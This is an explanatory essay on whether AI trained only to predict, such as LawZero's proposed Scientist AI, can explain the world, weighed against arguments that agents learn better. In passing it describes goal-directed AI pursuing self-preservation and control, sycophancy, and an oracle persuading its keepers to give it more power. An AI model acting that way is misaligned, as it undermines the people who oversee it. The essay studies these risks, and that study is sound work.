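# Explaining the world without goal-directed training: what non-agentic AI systems can and cannot do

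## What it means to train a system without goals

Machine learning adjusts software in many small steps until it does well on some measure, and the choice of measure shapes the resulting system. Developers can score a system on how well it describes existing data, or they can reward it for what happens after it acts. Most leading AI systems of 2026 were trained in both ways. Some researchers, most prominently the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, want to build powerful systems using only the first.

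The motive for training a system without goals is safety. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio argued that staying in operation and gaining control over the world help with almost any other goal. A capable system that pursues goals may therefore pursue these two as well, even though nobody asked it to.

### Two ways to train

Take a model that forecasts rain. Its developers have a record of several thousand past days, with the measurements from each evening and a note of whether it rained the next day. The model gives a probability of rain for each day, and the developers adjust it so that the weather that really occurred would have received more probability. This is predictive training: the score depends only on how much probability the system gave to data already collected. The usual score is the logarithm of that probability, with a minus sign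 so that lower is better:

S = −log p(y)

Here y is what happened and p(y) is the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 80% rain has a loss of 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry. A forecast of 99% has a loss of almost zero if it rains and 4.61 if it doesn't, so misplaced certainty is penalized heavily. The sum of log p(y) over the whole record is the log-likelihood, which training maximizes.

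Statisticians call a score like this "proper". *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review, traces such scores to meteorology, where forecasters needed a fair way to grade probabilities. They are fair because the true distribution gets the best score on average, as *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) sets out. Suppose it rains after 70% of evenings of a certain kind. A forecaster who always answers 70% gets an average penalty of 0.61. Any other answer raises the average penalty, for example to 0.76 for 90% and 0.69 for 50%.

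A chess program that learns by playing many games gets a reward for each win, and after each round the training procedure makes the moves that led to wins more likely. This is goal-directed training, which rewards a system for the outcomes its outputs bring about. Each move changes the board, and the reward depends on what follows, whereas a forecast of last March's rain cannot change how much it rained.

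Developers can train a system with or without goals on the same subject matter. For example, they could train a program to predict the next move in a library of old games. The program would score well for predicting a blunder where the human player blundered, and training would not reward it for finding a better move.

### Three pillars of agency

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, treats agency as a matter of degree and divides it into three "pillars". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduced this account, building on earlier frameworks by David Krueger and Max Tegmark. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) restated it.

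Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning from existing knowledge. Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about how the world turns out, and it is by far the hardest of the three to define.

LawZero's test for whether a system is goal-directed is whether it breaks a symmetry. Before anyone picks a goal, nothing about chess favors a win for one side over a loss. The reward introduces that preference, and it could just as easily have introduced the opposite one. If its sign were flipped, the same procedure would produce a program that plays to lose. The log score doesn't favor any outcome over another. If the labels "rain" and "dry" were swapped throughout the weather record, the training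 would run exactly as before.

Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, has no goal if its developers train it on log-likelihood, but has a preference if they artificially give one class double weight. Suppose a classifier sorts medical scans into "tumor" and "clear", and every tumor case counts twice in the score. Where the evidence supports a probability p of a tumor, the answer with the best average score is 2p/(1 + p) instead of p, so evidence that supports 20% produces an answer of 33%. The developers may have an excellent reason for the extra weight, since a missed tumor is worse than a false alarm. But the classifier's answer now depends partly on what people want to happen, when it should depend only on the evidence.

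The log score is exactly neutral only in the ideal case, though. The true distribution gets the best expected score under every proper score, but *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* also notes that the ranking of imperfect forecasts generally depends on the score used. Since all real models are imperfect, the people who choose the score are favoring some errors over others, although this is far from giving the model a goal.

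On this account, an entity is agentic to the extent that it ranks high on all three pillars. Bengio and colleagues claimed in 2025 that removing any one of them would deal with most risks of losing control. Fornasiere and colleagues claimed more modestly that it would substantially reduce risk.

Today's language models sit at quite different points on this scale. A base model, which is trained to predict text but not trained on rewards, may be highly intelligent, but its only affordance is to produce more text. According to LawZero, it has no goals as a predictor of its training text. But people with goals wrote that text. If a base model is given an opening passage in which someone is trying to achieve something, the most likely continuation is what such a person would have written next. The result can look goal-directed even though no reward shaped it.

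Chatbots stand higher on the scale. Their developers start from a base model and then reward answers that human raters approve of, or that other AI systems predict those raters would approve of. Bengio blames this stage for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The agents of 2026 rank high on all three pillars. Developers also reward them for completing tasks in the outside world and connect them to software tools. Many also learn through rewards to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. An agent may share its base model and most of its knowledge with a chatbot, so intelligence is not the main difference between them.

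### Predicting, explaining and acting

A predictor takes a question and returns a probability, and does nothing else. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a predictor that assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". A language model also computes probabilities, but these measure how likely one string of words is to follow another, so a false sentence that people often repeat can have a high probability.

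An explanation identifies the mechanism behind an observation, so it lets us say what would happen if something were different. Accurate prediction doesn't require this. A falling barometer predicts storms well, but pushing its needle down doesn't cause one. Statisticians write do(x) for setting a variable to x from outside, as opposed to observing that it has the value x. The probability of a storm is high given a low needle, but given do(low needle) it is the same as before anyone touched the barometer. The mechanism here is a drop in air pressure, which moves the needle and also accompanies the storm. A long record of needle readings and storms might support excellent forecasts without showing which of the two, if either, causes the other.

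Fornasiere and colleagues would ask a predictor how likely a car that swerves left is to miss a child in the road. Choosing to turn the wheel also requires a reason to treat one outcome as better than the other. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base their whole proposal on this difference. They distinguish honestly predicting what agents will do and what actions will cause from making predictions in order to influence what happens. They argue that a system could forecast a liar's next move very well without lying itself.

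### What "reliable" demands

A reliable predictor has to be calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of an image classifier, which should be right on 80% of a set of images if it is 80% confident on them. They stress that calibration holds only relative to a particular set of questions. A model may be well calibrated on trivia but badly calibrated on arithmetic.

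Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If it rains on 30% of days in some town, a forecaster who answers "30%" every day is perfectly calibrated but useless. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the missing quality sharpness, meaning how far a forecast narrows down the possibilities, and notes that proper scores reward both calibration and sharpness.

Predictive training seems to produce calibrated models even when calibration is not an explicit goal. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple sampled many answers to each question from models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, grouped the answers by meaning (so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one), and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated on all four sets of questions. The researchers propose that this happens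 because miscalibration is easy to correct. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from its top answers would improve its log score, and training tends to find improvements that simple. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics of the same score, with the corollary that a calibrated base model will also generate some false statements.

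The later stages of training tend to make a model's confidence a worse match for its accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six openly available models on multiple-choice questions from 57 disciplines. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but also widened the typical gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. In the smaller of two Gemma models from Google, the gap grew from about 6 points to 38.

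The comparison does not show whether rewards themselves do the damage, because instruction tuning usually combines them with imitation of good answers. The effect also depends on what is rewarded. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so even a blind guess has a higher expected score. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), researchers at MIT added a proper scoring rule for stated confidence to the usual reward for correct answers, and calibration improved where ordinary reward training had made it worse. Predictive training does not guarantee good calibration either. In the Apple experiments, base models lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering.

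A reliable system must also be accurate in unfamiliar conditions, which is harder to test. A rain model fitted to the last century's climate may match that century's records perfectly but be wrong in a warmer climate, and no score computed on those records will reveal the error. LawZero expects a system that has learned causal mechanisms to carry over to new situations as scientific theories do, though for now this is only an expectation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that a neural network's quick judgments can be brittle outside its training conditions. They also leave open whether a finite set of data holds enough information for a predictor to recognize every relevant hazard, however well it learns from that data.

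### From oracles to Scientist AI

The idea of a powerful AI that only answers questions is older than today's language models. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with first suggesting the name "oracle" for such a system. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the standard early treatment, defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and examines various methods of controlling one. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. A sufficiently skilled oracle with goals of its own could use its answers to talk its keepers into giving it more control.

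In terms of the three pillars, an oracle has few affordances, but its definition doesn't limit its goals. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" meant to limit both. It would explain the world from observations without acting in it to please or imitate people. They acknowledged its likeness to oracles, but explained in 2026 that the main change is timing. Earlier work tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence that already had preferences, whereas they want to train the system inside the box from the start, so that preferences are unlikely to form. Booth (2025) reported in TIME, in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, that Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to build the system.

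### Two questions and four positions

This program raises two questions. The first is whether training a system only to model data can produce reliable explanations of the world. The second is what people now do with agents that they couldn't do if AI systems had no agency. Reliable explanations might not replace every use of agents. For example, a predictor might explain disease very well but be unable to book a patient's appointment.

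LawZero holds that understanding does not require goals, so a system can learn how the world works, to any depth, from predictive training alone. Defenders of agents reply that a system that chooses what to look at and what to try will learn and think better than one that models whatever data it receives, an argument that goes back to a debate over "tool AI". A more radical objection is that explanation requires acting on the world, because passive observation often cannot distinguish causation from correlation. The remaining position is that many tasks need agency, but that it should be kept out of the trained model. The model only makes predictions, and ordinary code around it, which people can read and check, makes the choices.

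## The case that understanding needs no goals

The same equations predict eclipses and asteroid impacts, and they contain no preference for either. Bengio thinks a machine could understand medicine, politics and human motives in the same way, without preferring any outcome. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares such a machine to an idealized theoretical scientist, who tries to make sense of the data but doesn't plan experiments.

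The claim that understanding needs no goals is about capability as well as safety. A weather model clearly needs no goals, since it learns from measurements. But most of the evidence about people and societies is text, and a system that learns to continue text can also imitate its writers' goals and errors, as Fornasiere and colleagues point out. The Scientist AI would learn from the same text, but it would have to explain why people wrote it.

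### Turning text into evidence

LawZero would begin by rewriting the training data so that "X" becomes "this source said X", a step it calls contextualization. This can turn a false sentence into a true one. For example, "the Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes true when rewritten as "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth".

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues put each record in one of two forms. The factual form is for direct measurements, proven statements and the output of programs that someone has run. Almost everything else becomes a "communication act", which records who said something, where and when. Bengio would treat even the claims in a scientific paper as communication acts.

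Text that makes no claim can go through the same process, so "Hello!" becomes "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'". This also lets the designers avoid some philosophical disputes, such as whether "torture is wrong" can be true or false, because philosophers all accept that some people have said it. But the accuracy argument then covers only statements with a definite truth value.

Factual records would make up a small share of the data, but Bengio said in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that the method could not work without them. He considers computer programs the most important source, because anyone can run a program and nobody can reasonably dispute the output. The form of the facts matters more than their content. No theorem will help with a question about psychology, but theorems and program outputs teach the network the difference between a sentence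 about the world and a sentence about what somebody said. Users can then ask about psychology in the factual form.

Bengio and colleagues list what the rewriting must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. Wiblin suggested that existing language models could do most of the labeling, with some human oversight, and Bengio said this was the plan. He expects a small percentage of errors to make little difference.

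### The posterior and the preference for short theories

The predictor estimates Q(y | x), the probability that statement y is true given context x. For example, x might describe a patient and a treatment, and y might be "the patient recovers within a month". Because statements are written as ordinary sentences, users could also ask about things absent from the training data, as long as the network can interpret the sentence.

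The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior. Imagine a list of all possible theories of how the world works, each written as a program that computes how probable any observation is. Every theory starts with a prior probability. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the probability that the theory gave to the data, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The answer to a question is an average over the theories, weighted by these new probabilities:

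P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, W) × P(W | x, D)

Here D is the data, W is a theory, and the sum runs over all theories. Suppose one theory has a weight of 2/3 and gives the patient a 60% chance of recovery, and its only rival, with a weight of 1/3, gives 30%. The weighted average is 50%. A system that used only the theory with the most weight would answer 60%, which is more optimistic than the evidence supports.

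Without a sensible prior, this procedure could not settle on a theory, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data. For example, a theory in which gravity always obeys the same law fits all past measurements exactly as well as one that adds an exception starting next Tuesday. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that falls exponentially with the length of a theory. In the standard version, each extra bit of description halves the prior probability, so a theory that needs ten more bits starts out 1,024 times less probable. The theory with the exception takes more bits to describe and fits the data no better, so it remains less probable.

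A longer theory can still be preferred if it makes the data more probable by a factor larger than the penalty for its extra length. Ten bits is only slightly more than one typed character, so in a large body of data, a real regularity soon improves the fit enough to offset the length of its description.

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, because there are far too many theories. LawZero would instead train a neural network to approximate it, using a measure of error that reaches its minimum only when the network's answers equal the posterior. The 2026 paper states this as a requirement but doesn't specify a measure. Bengio and colleagues argued in their 2025 proposal that more computing power should make the system more accurate because training has this single best solution. Bengio told Wiblin that training would also push the network toward coherent answers. For example, it would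 penalize a network that gave 80% to "the drug works" and 40% to "the drug does not work". LawZero also requires consequence invariance, meaning that training may never select a predictor for what its predictions cause in the world.

### Hidden facts and the Explainer

Contextualized data alone would only produce a very good predictor of what people say. The design uses latent variables to get from "this source said X" to whether X is true. These are statements that no record settles but whose truth would help explain the records. Whenever someone claims X, the network has to assign a probability to "X is true" as a possible part of the explanation.

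The network doesn't have to treat a claim in its data as true. If many people say that the Earth is flat, the network could explain this better by inferring that they belong to a community with a shared false belief, because that explanation also fits the rest of the data about the planet.

Bengio and colleagues expect facts to provide most of the explanation for what people write. If a chemical is poisonous, that one fact accounts for a laboratory report, a warning label and a news story about an accident, whereas a model that only tracks what people say has to account for each separately. Facts must also be consistent with one another. When two people contradict each other, it is true that each made their claim, but the claims can't both be true. A mistaken hypothesis about the world is therefore likely to conflict with evidence from another source.

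There are too many possible latent statements to consider them all, so a component called the Explainer proposes a few that seem relevant to the question. The predictor then gives each one a probability. The system draws truth values at random according to these probabilities, works out the answer for each draw, and averages the results. Bengio and colleagues compare this process to slow, deliberate reasoning, and they compare the network's immediate answer to intuition.

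For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose the steps of a proof. If the predictor assigns each step a high probability given the earlier ones, the conjecture's probability may rise well above the network's first estimate. Users can also read the proposed statements as an explanation of the answer.

The Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call it the "generator", say that it may even produce misleading arguments, provided the predictor evaluates them neutrally. They draw on a well-known result in computer science that a limited but reliable verifier can benefit greatly from the suggestions of a powerful prover it doesn't trust. However, the predictor can only judge the explanations it receives, so if the Explainer never proposes the right one, the average may be badly off.

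### Ten reports about one drug

Suppose ten news outlets report that a new drug works. Before reading the reports, we think the drug is as likely to work as not. Each outlet is twice as likely to publish such a report if the drug works as if it doesn't, for example 80% against 40%.

If the ten outlets investigated independently, each report doubles the odds. Ten doublings turn even odds into 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. But if all ten copied the same press release, they would have done so whether or not it was true, so only the press release counts as evidence and the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%.

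Contextualized data help distinguish independent reports from copies of a press release. Each record gives the outlet and the date, and the press release has its own record. Suppose ten outlets publish reports within hours of the press release, and all ten reports contain the same sentence. The Explainer can propose the statement "these outlets copied the press release", and the predictor can compare it with the alternative that they wrote independently. If each independent writer had a one in a thousand chance of choosing that sentence, the chance that the other nine reports would match the first is one in 10²⁷. Copying would make the match almost certain, so it is the more probable explanation even if it seemed quite unlikely beforehand.

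The clues will often be weaker, perhaps because the outlets paraphrased. The predictor might then give copying a probability of 90%. In about nine in ten of the random draws, the reports would count as copies and the drug would have a 67% chance of working. In the rest, the reports would count as independent and the chance would be 99.9%. The average is 70%.

The same reasoning applies to the press release. If companies announce success for 90% of the drugs that work and 85% of those that don't, an announcement barely changes the odds that a drug works, and ten copies of it change them no more than one does.

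A model that only learns to continue text may get this wrong. The ten reports give it ten more examples of "works" following the name of the drug, so its score improves if it gives that word more probability. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point with an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. Each additional copy makes an ordinary model more likely to repeat the claim, while a model that learns from contextualized data only learns more about the people who make the claim.

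Wiblin objected that today's language models don't repeat the claim that the Earth is flat, even though plenty of people make it. Bengio agreed, but said the models clearly reproduce biases that most people share. Large models can avoid repeating some false claims because inferring who is writing, and what that person is likely to know, helps them predict text. Both men thought current models probably already represent the truth internally to some extent.

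So imitation may well teach a model to recognize copied reports, but asking the model about them remains a problem. A language model answers a question as some kind of writer would, and that answer may differ from what the model's internal representations imply. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The factual form gives users another way to ask, but Bengio and colleagues describe it as only a partial solution, because a network might hold information that is never expressed in words.

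Contextualization also can't supply clues that the text never contained. If ten outlets thoroughly rewrite a press release without mentioning it, the predictor can rely only on how often such outlets copy in general.

### What the proofs establish

The accuracy argument in the July 2026 paper has four components. They differ a great deal in how firmly the paper supports them.

| Component | What it depends on | Status |
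|---|---|---|
| Contextualized data give the learning problem a definite answer | Correct sorting of the records and a fixed prior | Follows from the definitions |
| Hidden facts favor explanation over imitation | Facts dominate the best explanations, and factual sentences keep their intended meaning | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| The predictor's answers approach the posterior | Training succeeds, and the data are informative enough | Convergence on users' questions is assumed; a result for deducible statements is proved in the limit of data and compute |
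| Confidence that the posterior does not share becomes rare | The same convergence on users' questions | Proved from that assumption, in the limit of compute |

The proof about misplaced confidence is short. Suppose we count a failure whenever the predictor gives more than 95% probability to a statement to which the posterior gives less than 90%. The two then differ by more than five percentage points. Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, differences of any fixed size become rare among the questions users ask, which implies that failures become rare too.

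Almost all of the difficulty lies in the assumption that training reaches the best solution. Real training may stop improving long before then, and the paper doesn't estimate how much computing power would be enough. "Rare" is also measured over the questions that users typically ask, so a trained predictor could still be overconfident about unusual ones.

A predictor that matched the posterior perfectly could still give false answers, because the posterior can be wrong if the data are scarce or the prior is poor. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the class of theories it considers. They also require at least one candidate theory to be correct, which they think is reasonable because programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific model.

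Their proof for true-or-false answers covers only statements that someone could in principle deduce from the data. Most interesting questions, such as whether a particular person will commit a crime next year, can't be settled by deduction.

Bengio and colleagues get around this by asking about the probability instead. Given the prior and the data, the statement "the posterior probability that this drug works is between 0.65 and 0.75" is either true or false, even if the calculation is too long for anyone to finish. If the predictor's error is at most 0.02, any answer between 0.67 and 0.73 guarantees that the statement is true. They argue informally that this leads to reliable decisions about uncertain matters, and that step again assumes that training converges.

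In his 2025 talk, Bengio drew a modest conclusion from an earlier version of this argument. With enough data and compute, the system might still fail to report something it could have deduced, but people could trust it when it was confident that a statement was true or false. The mathematics supports this conclusion if training succeeds, but it gives much less reason to think that training would succeed for a network of practical size.

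### Where few facts are on record

The premise about meaning seems weakest to me, because the argument works only if "X is true" means the same in politics as in mathematics.

The network's training data contains many statements in the factual form about mathematics and programming, but almost nothing except communication acts about human motives or the causes of a war.

Bengio and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that the network is trained on factual sentences in every field, because it must give a probability to "X is true" for each claim in the data. The same words also appear in many settings, including paraphrases, translations and contradictions. A network that gave a sentence a meaning different from its ordinary one would have trouble fitting all of these at once. They still say that experiments must check the premise.

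Wiblin suggested to Bengio that the method might transfer well from the hard sciences to psychology, or might fail completely. Bengio answered that it would fail by expressing uncertainty. In a field with too little information, the predictor would give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which is what a cautious user would want.

This answer deals with ignorance but not with a change of meaning. Suppose that in politics "X is true" came to mean "well-informed people would accept X". That reading would explain most of what people write about politics almost as well as the truth does, and no measurement would distinguish the two. The predictor could then be very confident and well calibrated about the wrong question. When an audience member at his 2025 talk asked which part of the program might prove hardest, Bengio named this kind of drift. He had arguments against it but could not completely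 rule it out.

The preference for short theories makes a network somewhat less likely to interpret the factual form of X as "well-informed people would accept X". That reading works poorly in programming, since nobody has an opinion about the output of most programs. A network that used it only for politics would need two meanings for one form, which would make its theory longer. But the added length might matter less than predicting political writing slightly better, so the preference for short theories can't rule out this reading by itself.

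Bengio and colleagues propose several tests of a trained predictor. Researchers could compare its answers to "X" and "someone said X", check whether its answers stay the same when questions are paraphrased or translated, and look for contradictions. Tests would be especially informative in fields where the network had seen mostly communication acts but the researchers knew the facts. Researchers will often lack such facts for questions about private intentions.

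### Cost and capability

Bengio told Wiblin that he didn't expect the method to cost significantly more than current training. It would use the same kinds of neural networks and the same raw data, and could adopt most improvements that other developers make. Only the training objective and the presentation of the data would change. However, a company that used the predictor to monitor an existing agent would have to pay for two models. Wiblin estimated that this would double the computing cost if the two were equally capable. Bengio called that roughly right, though he thought a specialized monitor could be smaller.

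It is uncertain how much more work and computing power this approach would need than ordinary training. Someone has to contextualize an enormous amount of text, and the Explainer's repeated sampling takes extra computing power for each answer. Today's reasoning models also use a lot of computing power for each answer, so the sampling may not be a large disadvantage.

Bengio also expects the Scientist AI to be more capable than a standard model with the same data and compute. Current models can write a chain of reasoning that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion, whereas the predictor would have to score each statement in the chain. He also expects the system to do better in unfamiliar conditions, because the causal mechanisms it had learned would still apply.

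In principle, switching to the new data format should not lose any of a language model's knowledge. Bengio and colleagues show how to recover ordinary next-word predictions from it. For any unfinished sentence, one can define a statement that is true if the next word is "cat", another for "dog", and so on, and the predictor can then estimate the probability of each. This shows that the format can express the same knowledge, but a system trained on it may not learn that knowledge equally well.

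Wiblin objected that if the method produced more capable systems, the companies would be putting more money and people into it. Bengio replied that the companies didn't really understand the method, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics. He also said that competition kept them focused on small improvements to their current approach, and that attention was scarcer than money.

LawZero released the mathematics in July 2026, so the first part of this reply is now much weaker. The second part is plausible. As Wiblin himself pointed out, a leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to an untested method could fall behind if the method failed. The companies' lack of interest is therefore only weak evidence against the method, but Bengio's case for higher capability has no direct experimental support so far.

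### LawZero's experiments and plans

As of late November 2026, LawZero had not reported training a Scientist AI at any scale on its *Research* page. In the only experimental paper there, Fornasiere, Bengio and others disturbed the internal activity of existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed one sentence, then asked them which sentence had been affected. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. The experiment may help researchers find out whether models can recognize that they are in training, but it doesn't test contextualization or the Explainer.

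In the April 2026 interview, Bengio described two kinds of experiment. In one, LawZero would train small models (under about 10 billion parameters) from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. This would be the cleaner test of whether the method improves honesty without reducing capability.

The other approach is to continue training a larger existing model with contextualized data and the new objective. Bengio hopes deception will fall steadily during this training. This approach would be much cheaper than starting from scratch and would produce a more capable system, but the mathematical guarantees would no longer apply.

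Bengio said that in early work, most of the openly available models his team tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on anything at all. He suspected that the models' developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. A drop in scores after Scientist AI training would therefore be hard to interpret, because the method might not have caused all of it.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement accompanying the July paper, still described the experiments on its assumptions as proposals. LawZero plans to use the predictor first as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action when the predicted probability of harm is too high. Bengio is willing to release a rough early version for this purpose even if it doesn't meet all the conditions of the proofs, and he wants to build agents on top of the predictor later.

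Money is less of an obstacle than it was. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started with $40 million in philanthropic funding, though in April 2026 Bengio put the total at about $35 million. In September, the PR Newswire press release *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺* announced that Canada and Germany had jointly committed up to $300 million. Bengio had said that hundreds of millions would be enough for a proof of concept, but a full-scale model trained from scratch would take billions. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, some critics fear that by then it would be too late to matter.

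## The case that agents learn and think better

Bengio expects a system without goals to be at least as capable as one with them. People worried about advanced AI were disputing that claim more than a decade before LawZero existed. Many of them concluded that a system able to choose what to read, what to try and how long to think would eventually overtake one that couldn't.

### A map service as a model for AI

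In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. He complained, among other things, that the institute took for granted that a powerful AI would be an agent (Karnofsky, 2012, *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*).

Karnofsky's alternative was "tool AI", modeled on Google Maps. The program scores many possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the critique, expresses the difference between a tool and an agent as two short lists of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then displays that action and its likely consequences, while the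 agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought that in nearly all software, programmers could separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out.

Karnofsky also anticipated the objection that a tool might have to collect data, which is already a kind of action. He replied that the tool would take its data as given and, if it needed more, would recommend how people should collect it. Once experience had shown that it handled particular steps well, people could let it skip approval for them.

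Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had already rejected a similar idea. *Dreams of friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs a powerful optimization process to acquire knowledge and to find the right answer among all the possible ones. The 2012 reply to Karnofsky added that "display the result" is much harder than it sounds. A driver can check a route, but a plan to cure a disease might consist of a DNA sequence whose effects no human could verify. If the programmers then told the tool to pick whichever explanation leaves the user with the most accurate beliefs, it would be choosing its words for their effect on a person. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky allowed that tools might be somewhat safer, but held that the mathematics of a tool was not much easier to get right than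 that of an agent.

Karnofsky's tool searches for the action that best achieves a goal, so it already ranks outcomes. Some of the arguments against tools depend on this ranking, so they have less force against a predictor like LawZero's, which only estimates how probable each outcome is.

Karnofsky later wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that reinforcement learning, the standard form of goal-directed training, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Karnofsky still saw some potential in tools, but now saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

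### The cost of waiting for a human

The independent writer Gwern Branwen made the fullest case against tool AIs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, with one argument about economics and another about intelligence.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a process becomes when one of its steps speeds up. Suppose a program needs one second to recommend a trade and a person needs one second to approve it. If engineers make the program ten times faster, the whole process still takes 1.1 seconds, so it is less than twice as fast. If they also remove the person, it takes 0.1 seconds. The better the program gets, the more its owner gains by not waiting for approval. Branwen thinks no high-frequency trading firm could be profitable with many humans involved in its decisions, which also means that losses can mount before anyone works out what went wrong.

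People can also become the less accurate part of the process. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

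Branwen's third point is that advice is usually a substitute for what people want. A traveler would rather be at the destination than know the best way to drive there.

YouTube is the essay's example of a company that moved from prediction to action. It replaced a model that predicted which video a user would watch next with one trained on rewards that accounted for each recommendation's later effects. The project's lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state." The change clearly worked, but Bengio wants to keep this kind of influence on users out of training.

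Kokotajlo (2022) argues in *Why agents are powerful* that better tools won't let people keep up with agents, because agents can use the same tools. Kokotajlo compares the human to a passenger in a car, whose muscles are no help on a difficult journey. Agents can also use what they gain, such as data and money, to gain more. Kokotajlo admits that the essay rests on analogies and intuitions and contains nothing like a proof or a decisive experiment.

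The pressure to let programs act on their answers can come from an ordinary wish to save work, even without a race between companies. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described writing programs that answer a question and then, once they do so reliably, giving them the power to act with as little human input as possible.

Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow this process. The argument is also stronger for some uses than for others. A delay of one second ruins a high-frequency trade but makes no difference to a theory of how a disease spreads, which scientists will spend months checking anyway. So the argument helps show which uses would be lost without agency, but it is almost irrelevant to whether a predictor can explain the world.

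### Learning as a series of actions

Branwen's more ambitious argument about intelligence is that agents will be better than tools even at inference, the tools' own job, because learning and thinking consist of choices that a system can learn to make well.

The choices occur at several levels. While answering a question, a neural network can concentrate on some parts of the input, decide how long to keep computing, or look something up in an external memory. During training, something has to determine which examples come next and how strongly each one should change the network. Before training, somebody has to pick the network's design. There are also choices about which data to gather. Branwen collects research in which systems that learned to make such choices outperformed systems with fixed procedures.

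A network learns very little from most examples in a typical data set, because it already predicts them well. Data from routine use also leave out the situations that experts avoid. A program that learns Go only from human games can play badly against a strategy so poor that no human in the data tried it. A program that plays against itself will come across such strategies and learn to answer them. Some data are also nearly impossible to collect without skill. A robot arm that moves at random will hardly ever grip an object, so a record of its movements contains almost no successful grips to learn from.

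Branwen also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent can do at least as well as any tool. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, and it will do better wherever acting helps. Branwen notes that the proof requires enough data for the agent to learn when acting is useless. The proof is also about the best possible agent, and the essay concedes that real agents are harder to build, may need much more computing power, and use up some of their data on learning how to choose.

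### Ten tests or a thousand

The gain from choosing which tests to run can be very large, and in simple cases we can calculate it. Suppose a material is brittle below some temperature between 0 and 100 degrees and tough above it. We want to find that temperature to within a tenth of a degree, or 0.001 of the range. Each test shows whether the material is brittle at one temperature.

If someone else picks the temperatures at random, most of the tests are wasted. After a dozen tests we may know that the threshold lies between 40 and 50 degrees, and from then on we learn nothing from the nine tests in ten that fall outside that range. It takes on the order of 1,000 tests before one is likely to fall within a tenth of a degree of the threshold.

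If we choose the temperatures ourselves, we start at 50 degrees. If the material is brittle there, the threshold is higher, so we try 75, and so on. Each test halves the remaining range, so after ten tests it is 100/1,024 degrees wide, slightly less than a tenth of a degree. Getting a thousand times closer would take about ten more tests, whereas random testing would take about a million in total.

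Computer scientists call the first method passive learning and the second active learning. The number of labeled examples needed to get the error down to ε grows like 1/ε for the passive learner and like log(1/ε) for the active one.

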